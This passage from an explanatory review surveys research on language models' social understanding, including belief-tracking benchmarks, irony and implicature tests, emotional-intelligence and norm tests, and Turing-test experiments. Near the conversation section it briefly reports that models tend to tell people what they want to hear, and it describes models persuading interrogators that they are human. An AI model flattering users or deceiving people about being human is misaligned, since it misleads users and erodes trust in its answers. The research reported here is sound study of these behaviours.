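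The strictest score counts a scenario only if the model answers every such question about it correctly. The questions all depend on who heard what, so someone who kept track should get all or nearly all of them right. People scored 87.5 per cent and GPT-4 scored 12.3 per cent. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the material, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 per cent. With 174 scenarios, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about plus or minus seven points, so chance alone can't explain the gap between it and people. However, the human figure comes from the original study, and a language model graded the rerun.

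The models sometimes credited people with knowledge they lacked and sometimes overlooked knowledge they had. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite error, leaving people off a list of those who knew a piece of information unless they had said something that proved they were following. The models did noticeably better when choosing between two statements of what someone believed than when listing everyone who knew.

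FANToM's answer key isn't always right either. In one scenario, Elena hears about Collin's New Year's Eve tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does know about it, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good a reading.

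*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English across 46 kinds of task. Of the 22 models tested, the Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while the best recent ones, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent. On the kinds of task that older tests already covered, accuracy clustered between 90 and 100 per cent, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

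Most models scored between 80 and 95 per cent on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On questions about what somebody else can perceive, the median score was only about 20 per cent, which is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. GPT-5.1 got 96 per cent of questions about hidden emotions right but only 62 per cent on the See-Know Task, which is about how people come to know things by perceiving them. Children usually understand the link between perceiving and knowing much earlier than they understand hidden emotions.

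So the models seem better at the parts of social understanding that people usually consider subtle. Tong and colleagues compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. This result also fits the earlier point that people seldom write down what everyone in the room can see.

The size of the gap is less certain. One of the tasks about other people's viewpoints has only five original groups of questions, repeated many times with different nouns, so a model that gets one question wrong will probably get dozens wrong. The models also had to reply with a single letter, without showing their working. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the questions, including those for the See-Know Task, so its score of 62 per cent on that task is rather odd and suggests that the format may have contributed to its errors. The researchers revised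 or discarded questions where the human annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1's draft answers, which may have raised its score elsewhere.

The table includes ToMBench, an earlier test with eight kinds of task. The ToMBench figures come from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

| Test | Model | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's 40 false-belief tasks | GPT-4 | 75% | Similar, for six-year-olds |
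| ToMBench | GPT-4 | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| FANToM, all questions right | GPT-4 | 12.3% | 87.5% |
| FANToM, all questions right (rerun) | GPT-5.5 | 67.4% | 87.5% |
| CogToM | GPT-5.1 | Over 80% | Not reported |

Tong and colleagues give no human score for CogToM, only how often two annotators agreed with each other. They agreed on every perception question. This shows the questions were clear to people, but the annotators were graduate students trained for the task, and their answers helped set the answer key.

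### Knowing what Mary knows

All these tests are mainly about what somebody thinks, knows or feels. In daily life, people use that knowledge to predict what others will do and to judge them fairly. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do the same, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a tube of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the tube in the supermarket and walks to the till.

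The three questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying, if she did, was reasonable. Mary can't see into the tube, so the correct answers are that she is unaware of the mould, will pay, and acted reasonably if she paid.

The stories avoid words like "sees", "notices" and "thinks", which might help a model recognize a test about minds. They cover ten kinds of everyday situations in which a character doesn't know something, such as a hidden fault in second-hand goods or what happens in a restaurant's kitchen. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those for which three human annotators all agreed that the character wouldn't know the key fact and would act accordingly.

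Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character in a story didn't know about a problem, such as mould, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if they did know. In most of the stories, it called a sensible action unreasonable. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, which covered what the character knew, what they would do, and whether their action was reasonable.

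A model that answers the judgement question wrongly might mean only that buying mouldy crisps is a bad result, whoever knows about the mould. Wrong answers to the behaviour question are harder to excuse. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer, reasoning that the neighbour would put safety first without properly considering whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

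When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent in predicting behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent in judging it. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting behaviour also improved a lot, to 82.8 per cent, but its accuracy in judging behaviour reached only 42.2 per cent. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. So, at least when predicting behaviour, the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it without a specific reminder.

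This is a weaker version of the claim that models understand people without acting on it, because predicting Mary's behaviour still means answering questions about her. But it could easily cause trouble in an assistant. Suppose a man asks for help replying to his sister, who has congratulated him on a job he has just lost. If asked, the assistant might be able to say that she hasn't heard the news, but it might still help him write a reply that treats her message as cruel.

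### Apples, oranges and films

The inconsistency in SimpleToM raises the more basic question of whether a model has one general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, or many separate habits that happen to give sensible answers. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that a theory of mind must be a single set of principles that can both predict what people do and explain it afterwards. They say it should be coherent, work in different settings, and give predictions that fit its explanations.

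The researchers started with an imaginary room where Jason is next to a closed box and about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container may hold apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied his beliefs, his preferences and the containers' actual contents, which gave 243 combinations, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open.

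Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box, which is nearer, holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. Always answering "box" is therefore right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did better than that. Its answers agreed best with a model of human reasoning that accounts for beliefs, desires and effort, so it wasn't just choosing the nearer container.

The researchers then moved the problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each may be action, romance or an action-romance. Every situation in the room has a counterpart at the festival, with waiting in place of walking and film genres in place of fruit, so a model with a general theory of mind should give matching answers. GPT-4o's answers were still closer to the human model than to any of the simpler models, but less close than before. Its predictions in the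 two settings correlated at only .48.

They also asked GPT-4o to infer what Jason believed or wanted from what he did. Its guesses about beliefs matched fairly well across the two settings (a correlation of .78), but its guesses about desires hardly matched (.18).

The last test stayed within one setting and checked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its own predictions. In Bayesian reasoning,

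*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

where *m* is the mental state to be inferred, *a* is the action and *n* is whatever else is known about the person's mind. Suppose Jason thinks that there are apples in the box and oranges in the basket, and a model predicts that he will walk to the basket with a probability of 90 per cent if he likes only oranges and 10 per cent otherwise. If he does walk there, and his three possible tastes were equally likely to begin with, the model should conclude that he likes only oranges with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82 per cent. GPT-4o's explanations didn't follow from its predictions in this way.

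Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the mental state it had just inferred from an action and asked it to predict what the person would do. Often it didn't predict the action it had just explained. They concluded that GPT-4o has no causal model of minds, because a causal model would use the same links between belief, desire and action both to predict actions and to infer mental states.

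The comparison between fruit and films is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Jason takes one item from a container, so if he dislikes oranges he can still take an apple from a mixed box. But someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. If such a person would avoid the mixed film altogether, four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes call for the distant option in each setting, but only two of the four are the same in both. Even a perfectly consistent reasoner would then show a correlation of only about .41 between the settings. If people only prefer a pure action film to a mixed one and will wait for it, the figure is about .78. So GPT-4o's .48 could partly reflect a sensible view of films.

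That objection doesn't affect the checks within a single setting, which are the better evidence. Still, the "human" answers came from a set of rules, not from people, and real people may not be perfectly consistent either. The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The researchers expect other models to fail in similar ways, but they haven't tested any.

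### Looking inside the model

A model's answers don't directly show how it reached them, so some researchers look at its internal numbers. In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang recorded these numbers while language models read short stories in which a character might or might not see something happen. Using simple classifiers, they could predict from the recordings what the character believed, separately from what was true. When they altered the numbers that carried this information, the models' accuracy on belief questions changed sharply. This resembles the earlier experiment with beakers, except that the altered information is about somebody's belief.

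In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in a version of Meta's Llama 3. Their stories had two characters who each changed the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other had done. The researchers copied the model's internal numbers from one story into another and watched how its answer changed. They found that the model gave each character, object and state a kind of tag based on its order of appearance, and looked up the matching tags to answer a question about a character's belief. If the story said that one character could see the other, the model created a further tag linking them and used it to determine what the observer had learned.

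These results are evidence against the view that a model passes such tests only by matching phrases. They are also more convincing than results from classifiers alone, since a classifier may find information that the model never uses. But the stories were short and very regular, and a method that works for two people and two objects may fail in a conversation among five. The results also don't show that the model uses the information whenever it would be useful. A model could store the fact that Mary is unaware but fail to use it when predicting what she will do, which would explain why reminders help so much.

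### Contamination, wording and missing people

*Understanding Large Language Models* argues that a test that is valid for people may not be valid for models. Unlike almost any child who passes the Sally and Anne task, language models have probably been trained on hundreds of papers about it, and several of de Haan and colleagues' models named the task in their reasoning. Changing the names and objects helps only a little if the plot stays the same.

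*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) uses a program to generate new stories, some with far more characters than any published test. It also includes control questions about where people went, which require just as much attention to the story but no reasoning about beliefs. Most models did better on the control questions. This suggests the difficulty is specific to beliefs, since a model that had simply failed to follow the story should do badly on both kinds of question.

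Small changes in wording or scoring can also decide whether a model passes. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning switched off, that Jake puts toys in a shoebox, writes a label on it and then reads "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked only "Why?", Claude corrected itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. A test that scores only the first answer would record a failure, even though a user would get the right answer by asking a follow-up question.

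Another problem with the altered stories is that people might fail some of them too. De Haan and colleagues had no human comparison group. In the flower story, Adu enters the room and is then described as not knowing what happened while he was away. A hurried reader could easily take the question to be about the moment before he looks around, and answer "chest". In another story, a driver who can't read arrives at a road sign, and the question is which way he will turn. Nothing in the story determines the answer, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Researchers need to give the same wording to people who don't know what the test is for before treating such failures as evidence of a missing ability.

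A model's failure is more informative when people do well on the same test, as with the strict FANToM score, but it still doesn't show which step went wrong. The model may have lost track of who was in the room, or it may have tracked this correctly but required too much evidence that those people were listening.

It is reasonable to say that a model can track beliefs in a given kind of story if it passes tests with new stories, those tests include cases where the character is right, and the model also answers related questions correctly. None of these tests settles whether a theory of mind exists at all, and Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that researchers have no method for testing this. For most practical purposes, it matters more whether a model will use the beliefs it has inferred. A correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence of that. GPT-5 correctly said 98.5 per cent of the time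 that characters like Mary were unaware, but still predicted that many of them would report the mould.

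## Tests of implied meaning, emotion and social norms

A model could track everyone's beliefs perfectly and still answer "Don't worry about the report, I'll do it myself" with "Great, thanks", missing that the speaker may be annoyed. It also has to understand implied meaning, emotion and social norms, which researchers usually test separately. On most of the written tests, the best models now do about as well as people or better. But experts usually write the answer keys, and few of the tests include voices or faces.

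### From words to meaning

Most work on implied meaning starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its purpose. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) lists the principle's four maxims. Speakers should give enough information but not too much (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or can't support (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner).

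Speakers often break a maxim openly, and the listener then looks for a reason. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether Sarah is a good colleague and is told that she's always on time. This answer tells them much less than they wanted to know. If the speaker is still cooperating, the most likely reason for stopping at punctuality is that they have nothing else good to say. The speaker can cancel this inference by adding that Sarah is also brilliant.

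Politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built on Grice's work, explains hinting as a way for speakers to protect each other's public image, or "face". In one test question, a wife points at a full bag of rubbish as her husband is about to leave the house and asks, "Are you going out?" The hint lets him offer to take the rubbish without her having to give an order.

The rational speech act model expresses Grice's reasoning in equations, which appear in *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a study of how language models play a guessing game. Suppose a teacher who has marked a test says, "Some of the students passed." Before she spoke, her listener thought it equally likely that some but not all of them had passed and that all of them had. "Some" is logically true in both cases, because if all the students passed then some did, while "all" is true only in the second.

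A literal listener, who considers only whether a sentence is true, learns nothing from "some":

*L*₀(some but not all | "some") = 1/2

*L*₀(all | "some") = 1/2

If he hears "all", he is certain that all of them passed.

Now take a speaker who knows the result and wants this listener to get it right. She chooses each word with a probability proportional to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth. If only some students passed, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 0, so she always says "some". If all of them passed, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1. Dividing each score by their total, 3/2, gives

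*S*₁("some" | all) = (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3

*S*₁("all" | all) = 1 / (3/2) = 2/3

The last step is a listener who hears "some" and reasons about this speaker using Bayes' rule:

*L*₁(some but not all | "some") = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4

His probability has risen from 1/2 to 3/4 because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would probably have said "all".

The result depends on the assumptions. If the speaker tries harder to be informative, so that the scores are squared before the division, the answer rises to 5/6. If the listener was already 90 per cent sure that everyone had passed, then after hearing "some" he thinks there is only a 1 in 4 chance that somebody failed. And if the teacher has marked only half the papers, she can't yet say "all", so he can infer much less from her "some". A good listener therefore has to consider what the speaker knows,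 which connects implied meaning to the belief-tracking that false-belief tests measure.

### Implicature, irony, metaphor and humour

Language models were poor at understanding implied meaning until recently. In 2023 Laura Ruis and colleagues tested them on exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves", asking whether the reply meant yes or no. People got about 86 per cent right. Most kinds of model did little better than guessing, although those trained to follow instructions scored higher. GPT-4 matched the average person when it wrote out its reasoning first.

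The same year, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on seven kinds of pragmatic question, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies, broken conversational maxims, humour and whether two sentences fit together. The largest models did well on many of them. When they got a question wrong, they tended to choose the literal reading, as people do. They struggled most when someone violated a social expectation, as in jokes and sarcasm.

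In 2025, Sato and colleagues reused five of the seven sets to test several newer models, including GPT-4o. They asked each model to answer immediately, to think step by step first, or to reason from a short account of Grice's theory. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

| What the question is about | Answer only | Step by step | With an account of Grice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite lies and other deceits | 97% | 93% | 97% |
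| Indirect requests | 93% | 90% | 95% |
| Metaphor | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| Broken maxims | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Irony | 69% | 86% | 92% |

In one irony question, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." GPT-4o got nearly a third of the irony questions wrong when it had to answer at once. When given Grice's account of implied meaning, it matched human accuracy on irony, and its overall score across the five sets of questions was higher than people's.

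GPT-4o answered one question incorrectly whatever instructions it was given. In the question, a teacher is discussing a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam and says, "This one is really sharp." According to the answer key, he means that she isn't very clever. But perhaps he has met her and thinks the exam was misleading. Sato and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining questions have no definite answer. If so, GPT-4o may already be near the highest meaningful score.

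Van Duijn and colleagues write that models remain well below people on pragmatics overall, but the comparison they cite dates from 2024. Their conclusion looks out of date for the strongest models, at least on these older multiple-choice tests.

*On the Same Wavelength?* uses a game that allows a wider range of answers than multiple-choice questions do. One player sees a number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue of a few words. The other player guesses the number. For a target of 70, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. The dataset covers 50 pairs of opposites and draws on 708 participants. The best models' guesses were about as close to the target as people's and correlated above .9 with people's average guesses. But guesses varied more between people than between a model's repeated attempts, so the models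 were better at giving the typical answer than at reflecting how much answers vary.

Humour has been harder for models. In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues asked models to match *New Yorker* cartoons with their captions, and the best were about 30 percentage points behind people. When GPT-4 explained the jokes from written descriptions of the cartoons, readers preferred a human's explanation more than two-thirds of the time. In 2025 Alessandro Zangari and colleagues altered puns so that they no longer worked. When they changed the last word of "Old LLMs never die, they just lose their attention" to "ukulele", a model still called it a pun, on the grounds that "ukulele" sounds a bit like "you-kill-LLM". On unfamiliar wordplay, models' accuracy at telling puns from ordinary sentences fell as low as 20 per cent. The models seem to have recognised the form of a joke and invented a reason why it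 was funny, much as some models attribute a false belief to a character in any story that looks like the Sally and Anne task.

### Missing competence or competence not used

A few paragraphs about Grice made GPT-4o much better at irony. It could have learned something new from them, or they could have led it to use an ability it already had.

The second explanation more likely accounts for most of the improvement. The account describes maxims in general terms and contains no examples of sarcasm, so it seems unlikely to teach a system to recognise a sarcastic father. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step also raised its irony score from 69 to 86 per cent, about three-quarters of the full gain, without giving it any information about language.

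The theory itself may have contributed less than it appears. Sato and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with only the name of a theory. It scored 90.2 per cent overall when given the name of Grice's theory and 90.0 per cent when given "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", which the researchers had made up and which holds that anything said from within 50 centimetres is a command. With the full account of Grice it scored 94.0 per cent, higher than with any of these controls, so the content of the theory probably helped somewhat. But Hu and colleagues wrote only 25 irony stories, so the 125 irony questions are probably the same stories with the answers in different orders. If so, the difference between thinking step by step and reasoning from Grice amounts to one or two stories.

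The instructions may also have given the model a hint, because they tell it to look for a mismatch between what somebody says and what they mean, and the researchers had chosen questions in which there usually is one. Most everyday remarks have no hidden meaning. A model that always looks for one might answer that a woman who says she likes her present secretly hates it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the same instructions also work on stories in which many of the speakers are sincere.

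For smaller models, a lack of competence is a better explanation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B got 40 per cent of the irony questions right when it answered directly and only 55 per cent with the account of Grice.

*On the Same Wavelength?* suggests that models also have abilities they don't fully use when speaking. Adding the rational speech act calculation significantly improved the models' clues but not their guesses. The calculation uses the model itself as the listener and favours clues that this listener would interpret correctly. The models could therefore judge how someone would take a clue, but didn't fully use that ability when simply asked to produce one. SimpleToM found a similar gap between knowing that Mary was unaware of the mould and predicting what she would do.

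This affects users because they hint at what they want without first explaining Grice's theory to the model. Someone who tells a chatbot "I don't know how to start this assignment" probably wants help starting it. In *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), people rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the model's instructions made such implied requests explicit. In a smaller follow-up, people also chose those replies more often in direct comparisons. The instructions included other guidance, so part of the improvement may come from better prompting in general. Reasoning models write out their working at length by default, which should narrow the gap between what a model can infer and what it uses.

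### Emotional intelligence and situational judgement

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence partly with tests that describe a situation and ask what someone in it feels or what they should do. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior about it, silently resent it or steal an idea in return. The best answer is to talk to his superior.

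Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original studies. GPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test. The old and new versions were about equally difficult when the researchers gave them to 467 people. Writing a usable question takes more than recognising the answer to an old one, because the wrong options also have to seem plausible.

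Employers use situational judgement tests to select staff. Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues (2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people on a test that describes social situations and lists possible responses. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the assistant from You.com chose suitable responses significantly more often than the people did. The chatbots' ratings of each response's effectiveness also agreed well with experts' ratings.

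These strong results count against the idea that models are bad with people because they are machines. But the tests are written, which suits a language model, and they reward conventional advice, which is plentiful in the training text. For example, most advice columns would suggest that Michael talk to his superior. Whether that would work depends on his superior, and none of these tests follows people long enough to measure how such advice turns out.

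Researchers also distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) from affective empathy (responding to it with feeling). Van Duijn and colleagues describe studies in which models do well on cognitive empathy and less well on affective empathy. The finding on affective empathy means little, because the tests were designed for humans and changed only superficially. For example, a model's answer to whether it gets upset when a friend is upset mainly reflects how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

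### What people find appropriate

Tests of social norms can use ordinary people's judgements instead of an expert answer key. Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2025) used Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviours are in everyday situations, covering 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. They asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each combination, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any individual participant's ratings were. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 per cent.

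The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average opinion, whereas the people gave their own. Someone who strongly disapproves of eating on buses may know that most people don't mind. In a fair comparison, the people would predict the average too. Even so, the models learned these norms, so knowing the norms of a familiar society evidently doesn't require living in it. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, so asking several of them wouldn't correct the errors.

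Models have more trouble with less familiar norms. Persian speakers practise *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals in which people often mean the opposite of what they say. A taxi driver may refuse the fare, and the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. Van Duijn and colleagues report a study in which leading models scored more than 40 per cent below native speakers in situations that call for taarof, because they tended to be direct in the Western way. A standard measure of politeness rated 84.5 per cent of one model's replies as polite, but only 41.7 per cent were right for the culture. The measure can rate a reply as polite even when it breaks the norm, such as warm thanks from a passenger who leaves without paying.

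### NICE and its fourteen people

Each of the 137 items in NICE describes a situation and asks a model to rank three possible responses from best to worst. A model scores only if its whole ranking matches the key, so guessing would be right one time in six. The items are in Chinese and mostly reflect life in China. Two researchers wrote them, and 12 other evaluators checked them. Qi and colleagues published results for five leading models in May 2026.

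The five models averaged .751, and 14 Chinese adults with a university education averaged .704. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at .788 and .786, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro (.747), Qwen3.6 Plus (.725) and Claude Opus 4.7 (.711). The table shows seven of the 11 abilities.

| Ability | Five models | 14 people |
|---|---|---|
| Using information about emotions | .956 | .827 |
| Social responsibility | .900 | .726 |
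| Managing relationships | .851 | .846 |
| Understanding unstated needs and feelings | .806 | .815 |
| Moral and ethical judgement | .717 | .732 |
| Knowing social and cultural rules | .672 | .714 |
| Communication | .428 | .518 |
| All 137 items | .751 | .704 |

The models' overall lead is less certain than the statistics in the paper suggest. Qi and colleagues report a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But they compared the 14 people with 15 model scores, which came from running five models three times each. The runs used settings that make a model repeat itself, so they add little information. If each model counts only once, the probability is roughly 3 or 4 in 100. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. When the researchers resampled the items, the likely range for people's average was .66 to .75, which overlaps with the range for every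 model, so people might have scored higher than the models on another 137 questions of the same kind.

Comparing the models with fourteen people is enough to show that the models have some ability, but the group is too small to represent the public, and its members all share a language and a level of education. Nurses or primary school teachers might have scored quite differently.

The models' largest advantage is in social responsibility, which Qi and colleagues define as explaining one's reasoning so that humans can follow a model's decisions, and protecting private and confidential information. This advantage is also easy to explain, since developers train their models to do both, while most people have never had to consider how an AI should explain itself.

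Communication was the lowest-scoring ability for people and for all five models, and the only one on which people were reliably ahead. The test had only 12 communication items, so the gap of nine points is about one item, and its margin of error only just excludes zero. The evidence on specific skills is weaker still, because the 12 items cover six of them, and differences between models on a single skill could depend on one or two questions. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 got every item on conversations of several turns right, while Qwen3.6 Plus got none right. On non-verbal communication, Qwen and Gemini got every item right, and Claude and GPT-5.5 got none right.

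One of those questions, though, exposed a mistake by Claude and GPT-5.5. It concerns a first meeting, and one of the options is to bow at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked the bow last, and one of them explained that nobody does that. Claude and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second. GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow expressed politeness, but it apparently didn't picture someone bending that far in front of a new acquaintance. De Haan and colleagues suggested a similar reason why models miss a flower in plain view. All the models and people agreed on the best response, so scoring only that choice would not have revealed the mistake.

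A high score on NICE means agreeing with the psychologists who wrote and checked the key. The human participants agreed with that key on 70 per cent of rankings, and the other 30 per cent could reflect their errors or errors in the key. It would help to know how often most participants agreed on a ranking that differed from the key's. Milton's point about who writes the answer key applies here too.

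### SoMBench

In July 2026, a much larger test produced less favourable results. *ZenGen* (2026), a technical report, introduced SoMBench, a set of 3,481 questions about 284 social situations. The questions cover mental states, social norms, and strategic interaction such as bargaining and detecting lies. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 72.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each got about 69 per cent, and the small Qwen3-8B did worst with 42.7 per cent.

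These scores are low partly by design. The ZenGen team rewrote the stories or questions in an original set to make them harder, favouring versions that models got wrong. Just over half of the final questions came from this process. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked that the questions were still answerable, but the ranking includes no human score. So we can't tell whether 72 per cent is worse than an ordinary person would do, or usefully compare it with the 75 per cent average on NICE.

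SoMBench is more useful for showing what the models find difficult. They averaged 94 per cent when they had to pick one answer, but 56 per cent when several answers could be right and they had to pick every correct one. A model might recognise that the colleague who takes over the report is annoyed, but miss that she is also worried about the deadline and wants an apology. Models had a similar difficulty with the list questions in FANToM.

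The report's averages are inconsistent. The averages for the four question formats imply an overall average of about 69 per cent, but the averages for first-person and third-person stories imply about 59 per cent. The gap between formats may be real, but its size is doubtful.

The models also did poorly on norms. They averaged 52 per cent at recognising which norm applies and 55 per cent at detecting violations, with the best scores around 70 per cent. SoMBench requires a model to distinguish a breach of convention, such as coming to work in pyjamas, from a moral wrong, such as reading a colleague's diary. Condemning both in the same terms counts as an error. These results are compatible with the near-perfect predictions in Strimling and colleagues' study, because rating a familiar behaviour in a familiar place is much easier than working out which of several norms matters most when a junior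 employee catches her manager in a lie.

The models also did badly on questions about what a remark takes for granted, averaging 44 per cent. For example, "Has she stopped ringing him?" presupposes that she used to ring him. Claude Opus 4.8 again did best, but scored only 59 per cent.

### Voice, timing and video

A written test of irony has to include the clue in the story. For example, a father's remark in the car is obviously sarcastic because the narrator has just said that the children are fighting. Someone actually in the car might recognize the sarcasm from his voice alone. Written tests are therefore harder than real life because they remove some evidence, such as tone of voice, but easier because they spell out the rest.

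People can infer meaning from how quickly someone replies. In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The typical gap was around a fifth of a second, and answers that confirmed what the question suggested came faster than those that didn't. If someone asks a friend for help with moving house and hears "sure" after a second and a half, he may suspect that she doesn't want to. A transcript that contains only the word "sure" omits this clue. Adding "after a long pause" preserves it, but also signals to the reader that the pause matters, which the listener would have had to notice for himself.

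Models can read still pictures of faces fairly well. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a well-known test in which people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's mental state. GPT-4o did better than people when the photographs were the right way up, but worse when they were upside down. It was also more accurate with white faces than with others, while the human participants showed no such difference. But choosing from a few words to describe a posed photograph is very different from reading an expression that lasts half a second.

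In 2025 Kathy Garcia and colleagues studied three-second video clips of people doing things together or separately. People rated what was happening in each clip, including whether those in it were interacting. The researchers then tested how well the internal numbers of more than 350 image, video and language models could predict these ratings. Image and video models predicted physical features of the scene well but ratings of actions and social interaction poorly. Language models did better on actions and social interaction, although they had only one-sentence descriptions of the clips, written by people.

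The language models were given descriptions by a person who had already watched each clip and decided what was worth mentioning. A sentence such as "two people are arguing" contains most of the answer. The hard part seems to have been producing such a sentence from the video, which the language models did not have to do. Many of the systems were also specialised vision models, not assistants that combine pictures with language.

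Van Duijn and colleagues describe MoMentS, a 2025 test of such combined systems, with more than 2,300 questions about the mental states of characters in short films. Models scored only modestly higher with the video than with just a transcript. This could mean that the models make poor use of faces and gestures, or that the dialogue already answers most of the questions. To find out, researchers could give some people the transcript and others the film. If people gain much more from the film than models do, the models are missing something that people can see.

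## How models behave in conversation and in use

In most of the tests so far, a model reads about a social situation and answers questions about it. In a conversation, the model's own replies affect what the other person says next, and it has no list of answers to choose from. In some experiments, models have passed as human in short chats and changed people's minds more effectively than expert persuaders. In ordinary use, however, they seldom check whether they have understood a request, and they tend to tell people what they want to hear.

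### Passing as human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on personalised imitation, notes that this was a separate forecast, although people often quote it as the pass mark.

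Some experiments use a simpler version with only one witness. *Who are you?* describes one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when it was a chatbot. This version is easier for the machine because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with.

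In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used two witnesses, as Turing proposed. In their main experiments, 284 students and online workers played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with the two conversations on a split screen. The researchers told some models little more than that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others the persona of a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

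Interrogators had to choose one of the two witnesses, so if they were guessing, they would choose the machine half the time.

| AI witness | Persona? | Length of game | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
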